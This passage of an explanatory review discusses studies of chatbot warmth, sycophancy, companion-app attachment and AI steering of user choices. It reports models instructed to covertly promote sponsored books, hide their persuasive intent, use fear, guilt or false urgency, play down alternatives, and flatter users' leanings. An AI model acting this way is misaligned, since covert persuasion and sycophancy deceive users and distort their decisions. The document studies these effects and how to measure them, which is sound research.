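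The steering vector made the model more sycophantic as well as friendlier. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37 per cent at a λ of −1.5 to 89 per cent at 1.5, though the trial used a slightly narrower range of λ. Participants with a warm chatbot therefore also had one that agreed with them more, and the trial can't separate the effects of warmth and agreement. Agreement may matter by itself, since *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the effect named in its title, based on a study of 12 sessions over three weeks.

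### How the ratings changed

After each conversation, people rated the chatbot on scales from 0 to 100. Most of the results compare the two warmer settings with the two colder ones. People found the warmer chatbots 11 points more engaging in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. They tired of the warmer chatbots, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points a session, and got used to the colder ones, whose ratings rose by 0.19. This narrowed the gap by 0.36 points a session, or about 7 points over the month.

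A company that judged warmth by first conversations would therefore overestimate its lasting appeal almost threefold. It would still pick the warmer model after a month, unlike in Facebook's test of removing quality filters, where the result reversed. If the gap had kept closing at the same rate, it would have disappeared after about 12 more sessions, but novelty usually wears off fastest at the beginning.

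| Average over the trial (0 to 100 scales) | Warmer minus colder chatbots | Emotional minus political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on the chatbot | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
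| Intention to seek AI companionship (at the end) | +5.8 | +7.5 |

Warmth made users find the chatbot more appealing but no more useful. The topic of conversation had a larger effect than warmth on reliance, which covers wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and acting on its advice. People who discussed emotional topics relied on the chatbot more, although they found it less helpful.

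Engagement, attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship all peaked when the chatbot's warmth was set to a λ of 0.5. They were lower at 1, possibly because the chatbot seemed to overdo it. A company that adjusted warmth only to make conversations engaging would therefore end up near the setting that also produced the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model was about as warm as their chatbot at a λ of 0.28, so many companies may already be close to that setting.

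The table compares an average λ of 0.75 with one of −0.75. Most companies face a less extreme choice, because few would sell a chatbot as cold as the coldest in the trial. Going from the ordinary model to the most appealing setting changes λ by only a third of the gap in the table.

### Sadness, mood and well-being

Every Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended, a measure Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. Ratings averaged 6 points higher with the warmer chatbots. They also rose by about 1.9 points a week across all groups, and slightly faster with the warmer chatbots.

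Most of that rise came in the final week. On the first three Fridays, "finished" meant a break until Monday, but on the fourth it meant that the participant was about to lose the chatbot for good. The increase may therefore reflect this impending loss more than a bond that grew over the month. The sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week. It fell faster with warmer chatbots, although they still scored much higher on average.

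Participants also completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being before and after the month. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Warmth changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (95 per cent interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but small effects of a few minutes' daily conversation over four weeks.

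People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, about as large as the improvement from giving up Facebook for six weeks. Warmer chatbots lifted people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.5 points more than colder ones, but this benefit shrank over the month.

All the participants talked to a chatbot, so the lack of an effect on well-being means a warm chatbot was no better for them than a cold one. This result doesn't show whether they would have been better off without a chatbot.

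### Wanting more while liking less

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out. The two usually rise and fall together, but in addiction they can separate, so people pursue something they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues looked for this pattern in each participant. They measured liking by the ratings of how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, and wanting by separation distress.

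| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23 per cent in the bottom left are the worrying group. Kirk and colleagues estimate that about 25 per cent of people who talk to a warmer chatbot fall into it, compared with 21 per cent of those who talk to a colder one, or one extra person for every 23. The difference is larger, at one extra person for every 11, when people who discussed emotional topics with a warmer chatbot are compared with those who debated policy with a colder one.

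The one-in-23 estimate is fragile. Its p-value of 0.025 is from a one-sided test, which tests only for an increase, and would be about 0.05 in the usual two-sided test. The main classification also uses only the direction of each trend, so a drop in liking of a fraction of a point counts the same as a large one.

The table gives another reason for caution. Wanting rose for 68 per cent of people, partly because of the final week, and liking fell for 41 per cent. If the two trends were unrelated, 28 per cent would show both. The actual figure is lower, so people who came to like the chatbot less tended to want it less too. The warmer chatbots also lost more of their early appeal, which would put more of their users in the bottom row even if warmth had no effect on wanting.

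Separation distress is also an imperfect measure of wanting. Someone can be sad to lose a thing simply because they enjoyed it.

### How this differs from present bias

In the beta-delta model, people pursue a pleasure they really get but give too little weight to what comes later, so the temptation fades if the pleasure does. The user in the late-evening example continues because an hour worth 10 outweighs a later loss of 14, which a beta of 0.6 discounts to 8.4. Once the novelty has worn off and the hour is worth only 8, the same user stops, with the same beta. A user who wants without liking would still feel a pull of 10 and carry on, and would now lose 6 overall (8 − 14) instead of 4 (10 − 14).

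A daily limit could help both users, and comparing their planned use with their actual use would show overuse in both. Telling them apart requires data on how much they enjoy the hour as well as on what they choose. Kirk and colleagues measured enjoyment, but their participants had very little choice.

The trial paid people a fixed wage for daily sessions, with bonuses for completing each week, and allowed them to miss only one session a week. The payments gave people a reason to continue even if they were bored by the third week, and sessions lasted about ten minutes even for those who would have happily talked for hours. This was a sensible design for studying warmth, because everyone got a similar amount of conversation and differences in use couldn't distort the comparison. But because participants didn't freely choose how much to talk, the trial can't measure overuse or show how much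 people would use a warm chatbot at home.

Participants came closest to making a choice at the end, when they learned that the servers would shut down and could either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44 per cent did it. They had reported much more separation distress than those who didn't (66 points against 36), so the rating is somewhat related to behaviour. But people didn't say goodbye significantly more often to the warmer chatbots on average, partly because many also said goodbye to the coldest one.

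### Memory made little difference

For half of the participants, another model summarised their earlier conversations, covering facts about them, their preferences and feelings, and the advice they had received. The chatbot received these summaries with an instruction to use them. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember them, these participants gave an average rating of 84 out of 100, compared with 33 among the other half.

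Giving the chatbot a memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it, or on their emotional or social health. It moved their view of the chatbot about 3 points towards "friend" and made AI seem about 4.5 points more conscious. The effects may be this small partly because people already feel remembered by a warm chatbot. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warmer one rated it 13 points higher for remembering them.

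Short daily chats did not become much more compelling when the chatbot remembered someone's job and worries. This is reassuring about memory only in a narrow sense. On a commercial product, memory also makes it harder to switch to a rival, an option nobody in the trial had. The trial's chatbot was also not trained to repeat whatever had kept a particular person talking.

### One session compared with twenty

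Kirk and colleagues also compared the month-long group with people who had a single session. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month, which implies that roughly 28 per cent of the single-session group said goodbye. The month-long group reported a stronger intention to seek AI companionship.

These differences may not come from the extra conversations, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies. They recruited both groups from the same pool, but people who sign up for 20 conversations with an AI may be keener on it than people who sign up for one, and those who stay until the last day may be keener still.

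Researchers randomised warmth within both studies, so its effects can be compared between them. Warmer chatbots raised the intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points after a month of sessions, and by a non-significant 1.3 points in the single-session study. This is better evidence that repetition matters, but participants in the month-long study answered on the day of their last conversation, while those in the single-session study answered about a month after their only one. The month-long study's effect might also have faded if the researchers had waited another month before asking.

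People who debated policy for a month ended with better emotional health than the single-session group, while those who discussed emotional topics did not. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may therefore be a missed opportunity rather than directly harmful. This interpretation again relies on the non-random comparison with the single-session group. Only the 0.06 gap between the two topics comes from random assignment.

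### Assigned and chosen use in the OpenAI and MIT trial

An earlier trial of similar length, by researchers at OpenAI and MIT, shows how much results can differ between randomised use and use that people choose themselves. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

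The assigned conditions had no significant effects on the main outcomes, which were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. However, participants who chose to talk for longer than the minimum had worse outcomes.

Only the first of these findings comes from the randomisation. If someone's relationship ended in the second week and they started talking to ChatGPT for 20 minutes a day instead of 5, the data would show heavy use alongside loneliness even if the extra conversation had helped. The correlations are also small, as Guingrich and Graziano (2025) point out in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. In the 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments, comparisons of heavy and light users sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong.

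Neither the OpenAI and MIT trial nor Kirk and colleagues' trial assigned participants different amounts of daily use, such as 5 minutes for one group and 40 for another, so neither can show whether longer use causes harm. The OpenAI and MIT trial also had no group without a chatbot, so changes that all participants shared could have had other causes.

The collaboration with OpenAI also produced data on whom people want to confide in. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes short experiments in which sharing feelings with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time. It also describes a month-long follow-up study to test whether the change lasts. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), which describes the 981-person study, reports that preferences shifted substantially after personal and open-ended conversations, although nobody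 had told ChatGPT to provide emotional support.

This fits Kirk and colleagues' finding that emotional topics raised people's intention to seek AI companionship. Both results concern what people say they would like, not whom they turn to. They could be an early sign that people are replacing friends with chatbots, or people may have discovered a use for ChatGPT that they hadn't tried.

### What people did when the payments stopped

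Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 US adults to talk to the companion app Replika or, as a control group, to play the *New York Times* word games, for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent in daily screenshots as proof, and 155 completed the study.

The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial would usually miss any effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations. That is three times the drop in loneliness from two weeks without ChatGPT, so this null result is much weaker evidence than Kirk and colleagues' results on well-being.

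Guingrich and Graziano then asked whether people carried on once they were no longer paid, which Kirk and colleagues could not ask. Four weeks later, 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered (22 per cent) said they had continued after the trial, compared with 40 of the 65 word-game players (62 per cent). Six people were still using Replika, and 26 were still playing the games.

This counts against the idea that three weeks with a companion app is enough to get an ordinary person hooked. It is weaker evidence about people who seek such apps out, because the participants had volunteered for a paid study and were randomly assigned Replika, whereas most Replika users download it because they want a companion. The figures are also self-reported, and some players may already have liked these popular games.

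The comparison also does not show that the games are the greater problem. Someone who plays one short puzzle every morning, as planned, would count as having continued, just like someone who talks to Replika until 3 a.m. after planning to stop at midnight.

### Companion users over a year

People who choose companion apps often stay with them. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 US users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later, when 331 (75 per cent) were still using chatbots. All participants had used the app for more than a month before the first survey, so the study leaves out people who quickly lost interest. Still, the contrast with Replika's 22 per cent suggests that results from people assigned a chatbot may reveal little about people who choose to use one.

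Zhang and colleagues link sustained companion use to lower well-being, and their analysis suggests that less time with other people explains most of the link. People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person (a standardised coefficient of −0.17), and those who spent more time with others reported higher well-being (about 0.15). Zhang and colleagues combine the two into an indirect link of −0.02, so someone whose chatbot use is one standard deviation above average would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower through this route, a third of the size of the Facebook effect.

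The order of events is also uncertain. After accounting for later use, the analysis found no significant direct link between chatbot use at the first survey and well-being a year later. The negative links depend on chatbot use at the second survey, when participants also reported their well-being and their time with other people. Someone who became depressed in the spring, stopped seeing friends and turned to Character.AI would show the same pattern as someone who lost friends because of their chatbot use.

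Only 37 per cent of the original participants returned, mainly because most of the others had left the recruitment platform. Those who returned had started with lower well-being and less intensive use than those who didn't. The researchers adjusted for differences like these but could not adjust for anything that happened during the year to those who didn't return.

In a smaller study, *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) surveyed 114 people who had taken part in a five-week chatbot experiment a year earlier. They define problematic use as use that a person finds hard to regulate and that interferes with other parts of life. People who had reported stronger motives for using AI, even practical ones, scored higher on problematic use a year later. Using AI to manage feelings accounted for more of this link than how often people used it.

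The scale's questions may explain part of that result. The scale, which Suh and colleagues adapted, counts turning to the chatbot to relieve anxiety or helplessness as a sign of problematic use, so people who use AI to manage their feelings will tend to score higher almost by definition. The researchers also left out the item on trying and failing to cut down, because another questionnaire in the survey covered it. That item is the closest to the broken plans that present bias predicts. They measured problematic use only at the end, so they can't tell whether it developed during the year or was there from the start.

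### Whether heavy use is an addiction

Some researchers describe heavy companion use in terms of addiction. *Frictionless Love* (2026) reports that users of AI companions describe deep attachment, use of the companion to change their mood, and damage to their relationships, which it treats as consistent with signs of behavioural addiction. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose a behavioural addiction framework for chatbot use and suggest that intensive use may contribute to psychotic symptoms in rare cases among vulnerable users. Their article is a viewpoint based on early clinical observations, so it can't show how common such cases are.

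A 2026 review of 12 studies, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, reached a different conclusion. The studies do not show either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction, according to Dolan (2026) in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached*. The review defines problematic use as losing control of the habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite real harm, so relying on a chatbot for reassurance does not qualify by itself.

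The review shows that the evidence on chatbot addiction is thin, but it doesn't show that such addiction doesn't exist. It covers work from 2010 to 2025 and includes physical robots and older scripted chatbots as well as current ones. It is a narrative review, which interprets studies without pooling their results, and its authors lost their original search records and had to reconstruct their selection of studies. But other reviews are similarly cautious. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots, and *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* finds that the evidence on companion apps does not establish a clinical disorder.

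Kirk and colleagues' results don't settle the matter. Growing attachment with fading enjoyment resembles one part of addiction, but the researchers found that the response was weaker at the highest dose, and they found no harm to health from warmth. They think displacement, where chatbot use takes time from healthier activities, may be a better description. This is a conjecture, since the trial fixed the length of the sessions.

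Part of the disagreement is about what "addictive" means. When Allcott and colleagues call social media addictive, they mean it combines habit formation with self-control problems, which can be true of someone who loses 20 minutes a day and is otherwise fine. A clinician would want to see serious harm or a loss of control before using the word. Month-long trials that pay participants for their sessions can't test for either kind of addiction, because both depend on what people do when they are free to stop.

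## Measuring whether an assistant steers a choice

Month-long trials can record how attached people become to a chatbot, and company logs can record how long they use it, but neither shows whether it changed what they bought, believed or decided. Even a record of their decisions wouldn't show whether the chatbot steered them. If 30 per cent of people who shop for a kettle without help buy brand A, and 50 per cent of those who ask an assistant do, the assistant has changed what people buy, but the cause could be steering or good advice.

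To tell the two apart, researchers need to know which option the assistant is promoting (the target) and have some measure of which option is better for the user (the benchmark). Measuring minutes of use requires neither. If researchers don't know the target, the shift towards brand A may just reflect the assistant's information about kettles. Without a benchmark, they can't rule out that a paid promotion led people to a kettle that suited them better.

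### Books with secret sponsors

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 US readers of e-books to choose one to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. They set the target for steering by having software secretly mark as sponsored a random fifth of the books each person saw.

Some people used a search page that listed the sponsored books first. The rest talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the mildest chat condition, the sponsored book came first and had a neutral description. In another, the model was told to persuade people to choose it. Two other conditions also used persuasion, but in one, people got an advance warning and saw "Sponsored" labels, and in the other, the model was told to hide what it was doing.

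| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Kept the book over $1, before disclosure | Kept the book over $1, after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
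| Persuasion with hidden intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

The first column is easy to interpret because the sponsored books were chosen at random. In an ordinary shop, companies may promote products that already sell well, so a high share of sponsored purchases could reflect popularity. Here, a book's fame and quality didn't affect whether it was sponsored, so about 20 in every 100 people would have picked a sponsored book without steering. When the model tried to persuade people, 61 did. If 20 of those 61 would have picked a sponsored book anyway, the model changed the choices of about 41 of the other 80, or roughly half.

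The instruction to persuade mattered far more than the chat format. Chat placement raised sponsored choices by 4.4 percentage points over search placement, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI says adverts don't influence ChatGPT's answers. If so, ChatGPT's adverts are closer to the placement condition than to the persuasion condition.

Besides praising the sponsored books, the persuading models wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and they often attached warnings to the alternatives. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model did more to play down the alternatives. But the researchers didn't assign the models' tactics, so this doesn't prove that the warnings caused the choices.

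Few people noticed that the model favoured some books, but those who did could usually say which ones. In the persuasion group, 80 per cent of the books they named were sponsored. Salvi and colleagues combine noticing and naming into one detection score, which counts people who noticed nothing as zero. The score was 17.9 per cent for ordinary persuasion, 9.5 per cent when the model hid its intent and 35.1 per cent with labels.

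Sponsored choices were 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference is not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a drop of 15 points to a rise of 4, so labels may still help somewhat. The researchers ran the labelled condition about two weeks after the unlabelled one, as part of a second study, which makes this comparison less reliable than those within each study.

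### Whether the readers were worse off

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. In the persuasion group, 152 of 404 people kept the book at first. After the disclosure, 26 of those 152 switched to the dollar, so about five in six still kept the book. Another 5 people switched from the dollar to the book.

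This complicates the claim that persuasion harmed participants. If the models had talked people into books they didn't want, those people should have taken the dollar more often than the search group, even before the disclosure. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models created genuine conviction.

The cash offer is a weak test of harm, though, because it shows only whether the reader values the book at more than a dollar. If the model talks a reader out of a novel worth $6 to them and into one worth $3, they lose $3 but still refuse the dollar, both before and after the disclosure. Offering to swap the book for an unsponsored one from the same list would have come closer to measuring the loss.

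Most people in every group took the dollar, although the books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. Most participants were therefore choosing something they hardly valued, and they might resist persuasion more when choosing a pension or a car.

The keep rates also combine people who chose sponsored books with people who didn't, and the second group had little reason to change their minds after the disclosure. In the persuasion group, 17 per cent of those who had kept their book gave it up for cash. If 61 per cent of the 152 books were sponsored, and everyone who switched to cash had a sponsored one, then 28 per cent of those with sponsored books gave them up.

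Giving up a book after disclosure doesn't prove harm either. People in the labelled group had seen from the start which books were sponsored, yet their keep rate fell by 5 points too. The disclosure gave them little new information about the book, so some may have been reacting to the experimenters' account of the manipulation.

How much readers lost also depends on how well they would have chosen alone. If five books are worth $1, $2, $3, $4 and $5 to a reader and one is sponsored at random, taking the sponsored book loses the reader $2 on average if they would have found the best one, and nothing on average if they would have picked at random. Random sponsorship gives a clean estimate of how many choices the model changed, but it is little help in estimating the harm from a real seller, which might promote whatever suits the reader or whatever earns it the most.

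Researchers can calculate exactly how much a shopper loses by being steered if they simulate the shopper and set the preferences themselves. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) did this and found that a shopping agent harmed the simulated shoppers only when explicitly instructed to leave out an important feature of the rival product. A mild incentive had no effect. The paper acknowledges that these losses are not evidence about the welfare of real shoppers.

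### Manipulative tactics and changed minds

A team mostly at Google DeepMind distinguishes harm in the process from harm in the outcome. On this view, an assistant that tries to frighten or shame people into a decision wrongs them even if they ignore it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies that measured the two separately, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

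Participants used a scale from 0 to 100 to give their view of a public policy, their preferred split of money between two investment funds, or their preference between two food supplements. They then either read a set of one-sided cards or discussed the question with Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. One version of the instructions called for manipulative tactics. The other gave the goal but no tactics, and prohibited deceiving people or inventing facts.

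To measure the process, the researchers had a second model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3 per cent of replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent of replies from the model given only a goal. They measured the outcome by changes in people's views and behaviour. The table gives the share of people who switched to the side the model or cards promoted, counting only those who started on the opposite side.

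| Changed sides | Cards | Model given only a goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy studies, manipulative tactics were more than three times as common in one version as in the other, but the share of people who changed sides was only about 3 percentage points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Over 90 per cent of the goal-only model's replies contained none of the eight tactics, yet it changed far more minds than the cards did. A safety test that counted only tactics would therefore miss most of that model's influence.

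In the supplement studies, the instruction to manipulate did make people more likely to change sides. But the researchers counted tactics only in the policy studies, so they can't say whether the tactics were responsible. The cards in the supplement studies were also unusually persuasive. They were presented as reviews by other users, which made them harder for the model to outperform.

Individual tactics were not consistently linked to outcomes either. In the policy conversations, people were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, and the model may have turned to guilt because the person was already resisting. The model that detected the tactics was 95 per cent accurate on clear examples but only 57 per cent accurate on a set of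 harder ones, and such errors would make any real link between tactics and outcomes look weaker.

Akbulut and colleagues also report that outcomes in India differed from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons. These comparisons combine people who talked to the model with people who read the cards, so the differences may reflect how readily people sign petitions or spend a bonus rather than how easily a model sways them.

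These studies have a known target choice but no benchmark for which choice is in the user's interest. How much someone should put in a risky fund depends on their age, savings and tolerance for risk, and most policies have no agreed right answer. The researchers count a person who changed sides because of a good argument the same as one whom the model frightened into changing. For this reason, they call their measure "persuasive efficacy" and use it only as a proxy for harm.

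### Pushing people the way they already lean

Sycophantic assistants could do harm without steering people toward an outside target, by pushing them further in whatever direction they were already leaning. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this with 1,510 US adults, who each faced ten decisions from a set of 30. These included choosing how much of $3 to give to a stranger, deciding how to invest and estimating a tax bill.

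Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made three or four of the decisions in each of three conditions: alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, and after talking to a chatbot told to help them feel confident in their leaning. Because each person took part in every condition, habits such as always giving extreme answers affected all three about equally. This design can mislead if one conversation affects later decisions, but the effect was similar in the first five tasks and the last five.

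Conlon and Schwardmann measure the gap between the average final choice of people who leaned up, for example towards giving more, and that of people who leaned down. If sycophancy pushes both groups further in the direction they were leaning, the gap should grow.

| | Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning | Gap between the groups (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | 1.03 |
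| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by this count, yet it narrowed the gap by about a fifth. Extra sycophancy removed most of that effect but didn't make the gap wider than it was without a chatbot. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had expected a sycophantic chatbot to push the groups apart.

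The most likely explanation is that even a slanted conversation contains useful information. The ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations on the seven tasks that had a correct answer. Users may also expect some flattery and allow for it. The gap narrowed more among people who use AI at least weekly, which fits this idea, although regular users may differ in other ways.

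However, a smaller gap isn't always an improvement. Suppose people drawn to shares would put 70 per cent of their money into them, and cautious people 30 per cent. If a chatbot secretly promotes a share fund and both groups end up at 65 per cent, the gap falls from 40 points to zero. On this measure, the sponsored chatbot would appear to have eliminated sycophancy. Researchers would notice the problem only if they looked at each group separately and saw that the cautious people had moved 35 points and the others only 5.

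Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and were 1.5 points less likely to want it again, a difference that was only borderline significant. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's experience in April 2025, when test users liked a sycophantic update and came back to it more often. Conlon and Schwardmann gave participants a few minutes to solve an unfamiliar problem, whereas people bring ChatGPT their own business plans and quarrels, and presumably welcome agreement more on those. The researchers say sycophancy may do more harm in areas closer to people's identity, such as politics and personal conflicts.

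Their ordinary chatbot seems typical of current products. They sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including some released in 2026. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than their ordinary chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as the version told to build confidence.

### Measuring help

An experiment that can detect harmful influence can also detect helpful influence. In *Evaluating Behavioral Interventions at Scale with AI*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot try to motivate 2,719 social media users in the UK and US to cut down. Participants said beforehand how much they wanted to use social media, which provided a benchmark. On average, they estimated their use at 190 minutes a day and wanted it to be 104, and 82 per cent used it more than they wanted to.

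In a conversation of about 14 minutes, the chatbot drew out people's own reasons for changing, explored the pros and cons evenly, or argued openly that they should cut down. A control group talked to a chatbot about their daily routine.

| Compared with the control group | Motivation to cut down (standard deviations) | Reported use about two weeks later (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|
| People's own reasons | +0.52 | −11 to −12 |
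| Pros and cons | +0.21 | −11 to −12 |
| Open persuasion | +0.43 | −24 |

Based on these reports, open persuasion closed more than a quarter of the 86-minute gap between actual and desired use. People who had just promised a chatbot to cut down may have exaggerated their success. Chopra and colleagues found that reported use correlated closely with screenshots from participants who uploaded them, but this could be true even if the persuaded groups underreported by more than the control group. In a test involving real money, the first approach raised what people would pay for a year of an app blocker from $3.00 to $3.82, while the other two had no significant effect.

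Open persuasion made people feel more pressured and irritated than the other two approaches, but it produced the largest reported reduction in social media use. It might have scored worst of the three on a test that measured only the chatbot's behaviour. Whether the reduction helped also depends on how much each person wanted to use social media. The same 24-minute reduction would have put the 18 per cent who were not overusing it by their own standard below their preferred amount, or further below it.

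### Choosing a benchmark of harm

Objective mistakes are the most convincing benchmark where they exist. If two funds track the same share index and one charges higher fees, the more expensive one is worse for almost everyone. A researcher could tell an assistant to promote one of the two, chosen at random, and measure how much money people lose. Few of the choices people discuss with an assistant are this clear-cut, and researchers can't calculate which novel someone should read or how they should reply to an angry sister.

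Asking people to choose again after disclosing the sponsor allows for differences in taste, so it is better suited to books. But disclosure doesn't remove all of the assistant's influence. A reader who learns that a thriller was sponsored may still believe the assistant's warning that the rival thriller is slow in the middle. To remove that influence, researchers would have to correct the slanted claims as well as reveal the sponsor, and ideally let people compare the options again.

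None of these four studies measured later regret. Salvi and colleagues asked how likely people were to read their book within a month, but didn't check whether anyone read or liked it. Regret can reveal problems that appear only with experience, but it also depends on luck. Someone who followed sensible advice to buy shares will regret it if the market falls. In a randomised trial, a market fall affects the steered and unsteered groups alike, so a difference in their average regret is still informative. The harder problem is that people may feel no regret because they never discover the better option they missed.

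An assistant can't have influenced goals that people stated before the conversation. Two of Chopra and colleagues' approaches also lowered the amount of social media people said they ideally wanted, by 7 to 8 minutes a day. Comparing people's behavior with these new goals would miss part of the chatbot's influence. For an assistant that people use over many sessions, researchers would have to record goals before the first one. But earlier goals can be mistaken. The students in Berlin who thought they should read for 16 minutes before asking an AI tutor did best when they asked sooner. A person who plans to put all their savings into one company may be better off if an assistant changes their mind.

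The benchmarks can also give different results for the same person. For example, a flattering chatbot might encourage someone to quit their job for a weak business idea. The person already wanted to start the business, might stand by the decision after learning that the chatbot flatters everyone, and might not regret it until a year later. Only an outside assessment of the business plan would identify the harm in time to prevent it.

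## Why average effects can miss an assistant that adapts to each user

In the steering experiments, everyone in a group used an assistant with the same instructions, and researchers compared the groups' choices. The result is an average treatment effect, which is the mean outcome among people randomly given a treatment minus the mean among people not given it. This measure works well when the treatment is much the same for everyone, as with switching off autoplay. But an adaptive assistant behaves differently towards each user, depending on what it has stored or learned about them.

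Suppose Ana and Ben use the same assistant, and it mentions phone insurance to both. Ana asks what the insurance costs and says she could afford a new phone. Ben says he is always dropping his. In the next session, the assistant doesn't mention insurance to Ana, but it tells Ben how much it costs to repair a cracked screen. By the tenth session, Ana has read one neutral sentence about insurance and Ben has read nine warnings.

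An assistant that adapts to each user follows a rule that turns everything stored about that user before a session into replies. The user's response is added to this history, so the next session starts from a different one. Researchers can randomly assign people to one rule or another, but after that the rule determines what each person reads. The average effect still correctly describes what happens across all users if a company switches rules, but not what happened to any particular user.

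The logs don't solve this problem. Users who read many warnings may buy more insurance than users who read few, but Ben got the warnings because he was already worried, and worry alone may lead people to buy more insurance. Having each person try both versions is also risky if the assistant remembers its users, because what they told the first version can change how the second responds to them. Conlon and Schwardmann could have people try both an ordinary and a sycophantic chatbot because the conversations were short and separate.

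### When only 2 per cent of users are affected

Suppose half of all users would buy the insurance anyway. Among the 2 per cent of users who are susceptible, the assistant raises the chance of buying by 30 percentage points, from 50 to 80 per cent. It has no effect on the rest. Purchases across all users therefore rise by 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points, from 50 to 50.6 per cent.

The number of people a trial needs in each group is roughly

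n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

p is the share who would buy anyway, and d is the difference to be detected. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. With p at 0.5, the formula simplifies to 3.92/d². To detect a difference of 0.006, the researchers would need about 109,000 people per group. If they could recruit only susceptible users, the difference would be 0.3 and they would need about 44 per group.

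Finding those 88 people would mean screening about 4,400, which is still far fewer than 218,000. The screening would also have to be accurate. If only half the people selected were susceptible, the average effect across everyone selected would fall to 15 points, and the trial would need about 175 people per group.

With 1,000 people per group, roughly the size of Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, researchers would detect the 0.6-point rise only about 6 per cent of the time. A company could detect the rise in a large A/B test but might see it as a small success.

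Even a huge trial wouldn't show who was affected if it recorded only one yes-or-no decision per person. The same share of users would buy whether the assistant raised everyone's chance of buying from 50 to 50.6 per cent or had a larger effect on only some users, with the same average. Telling these cases apart requires either several decisions from each person or an earlier measurement that identifies the susceptible users.

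### When opposite effects cancel out

Suppose the assistant makes half of its users 10 percentage points more likely to buy and the other half 10 points less likely. The purchase rate goes from 50 per cent to 60 in one half and to 40 in the other, so the average effect is zero, and adding participants to the study would not change that. An assistant that strengthens whatever political view a user already holds could have this effect on an election poll.

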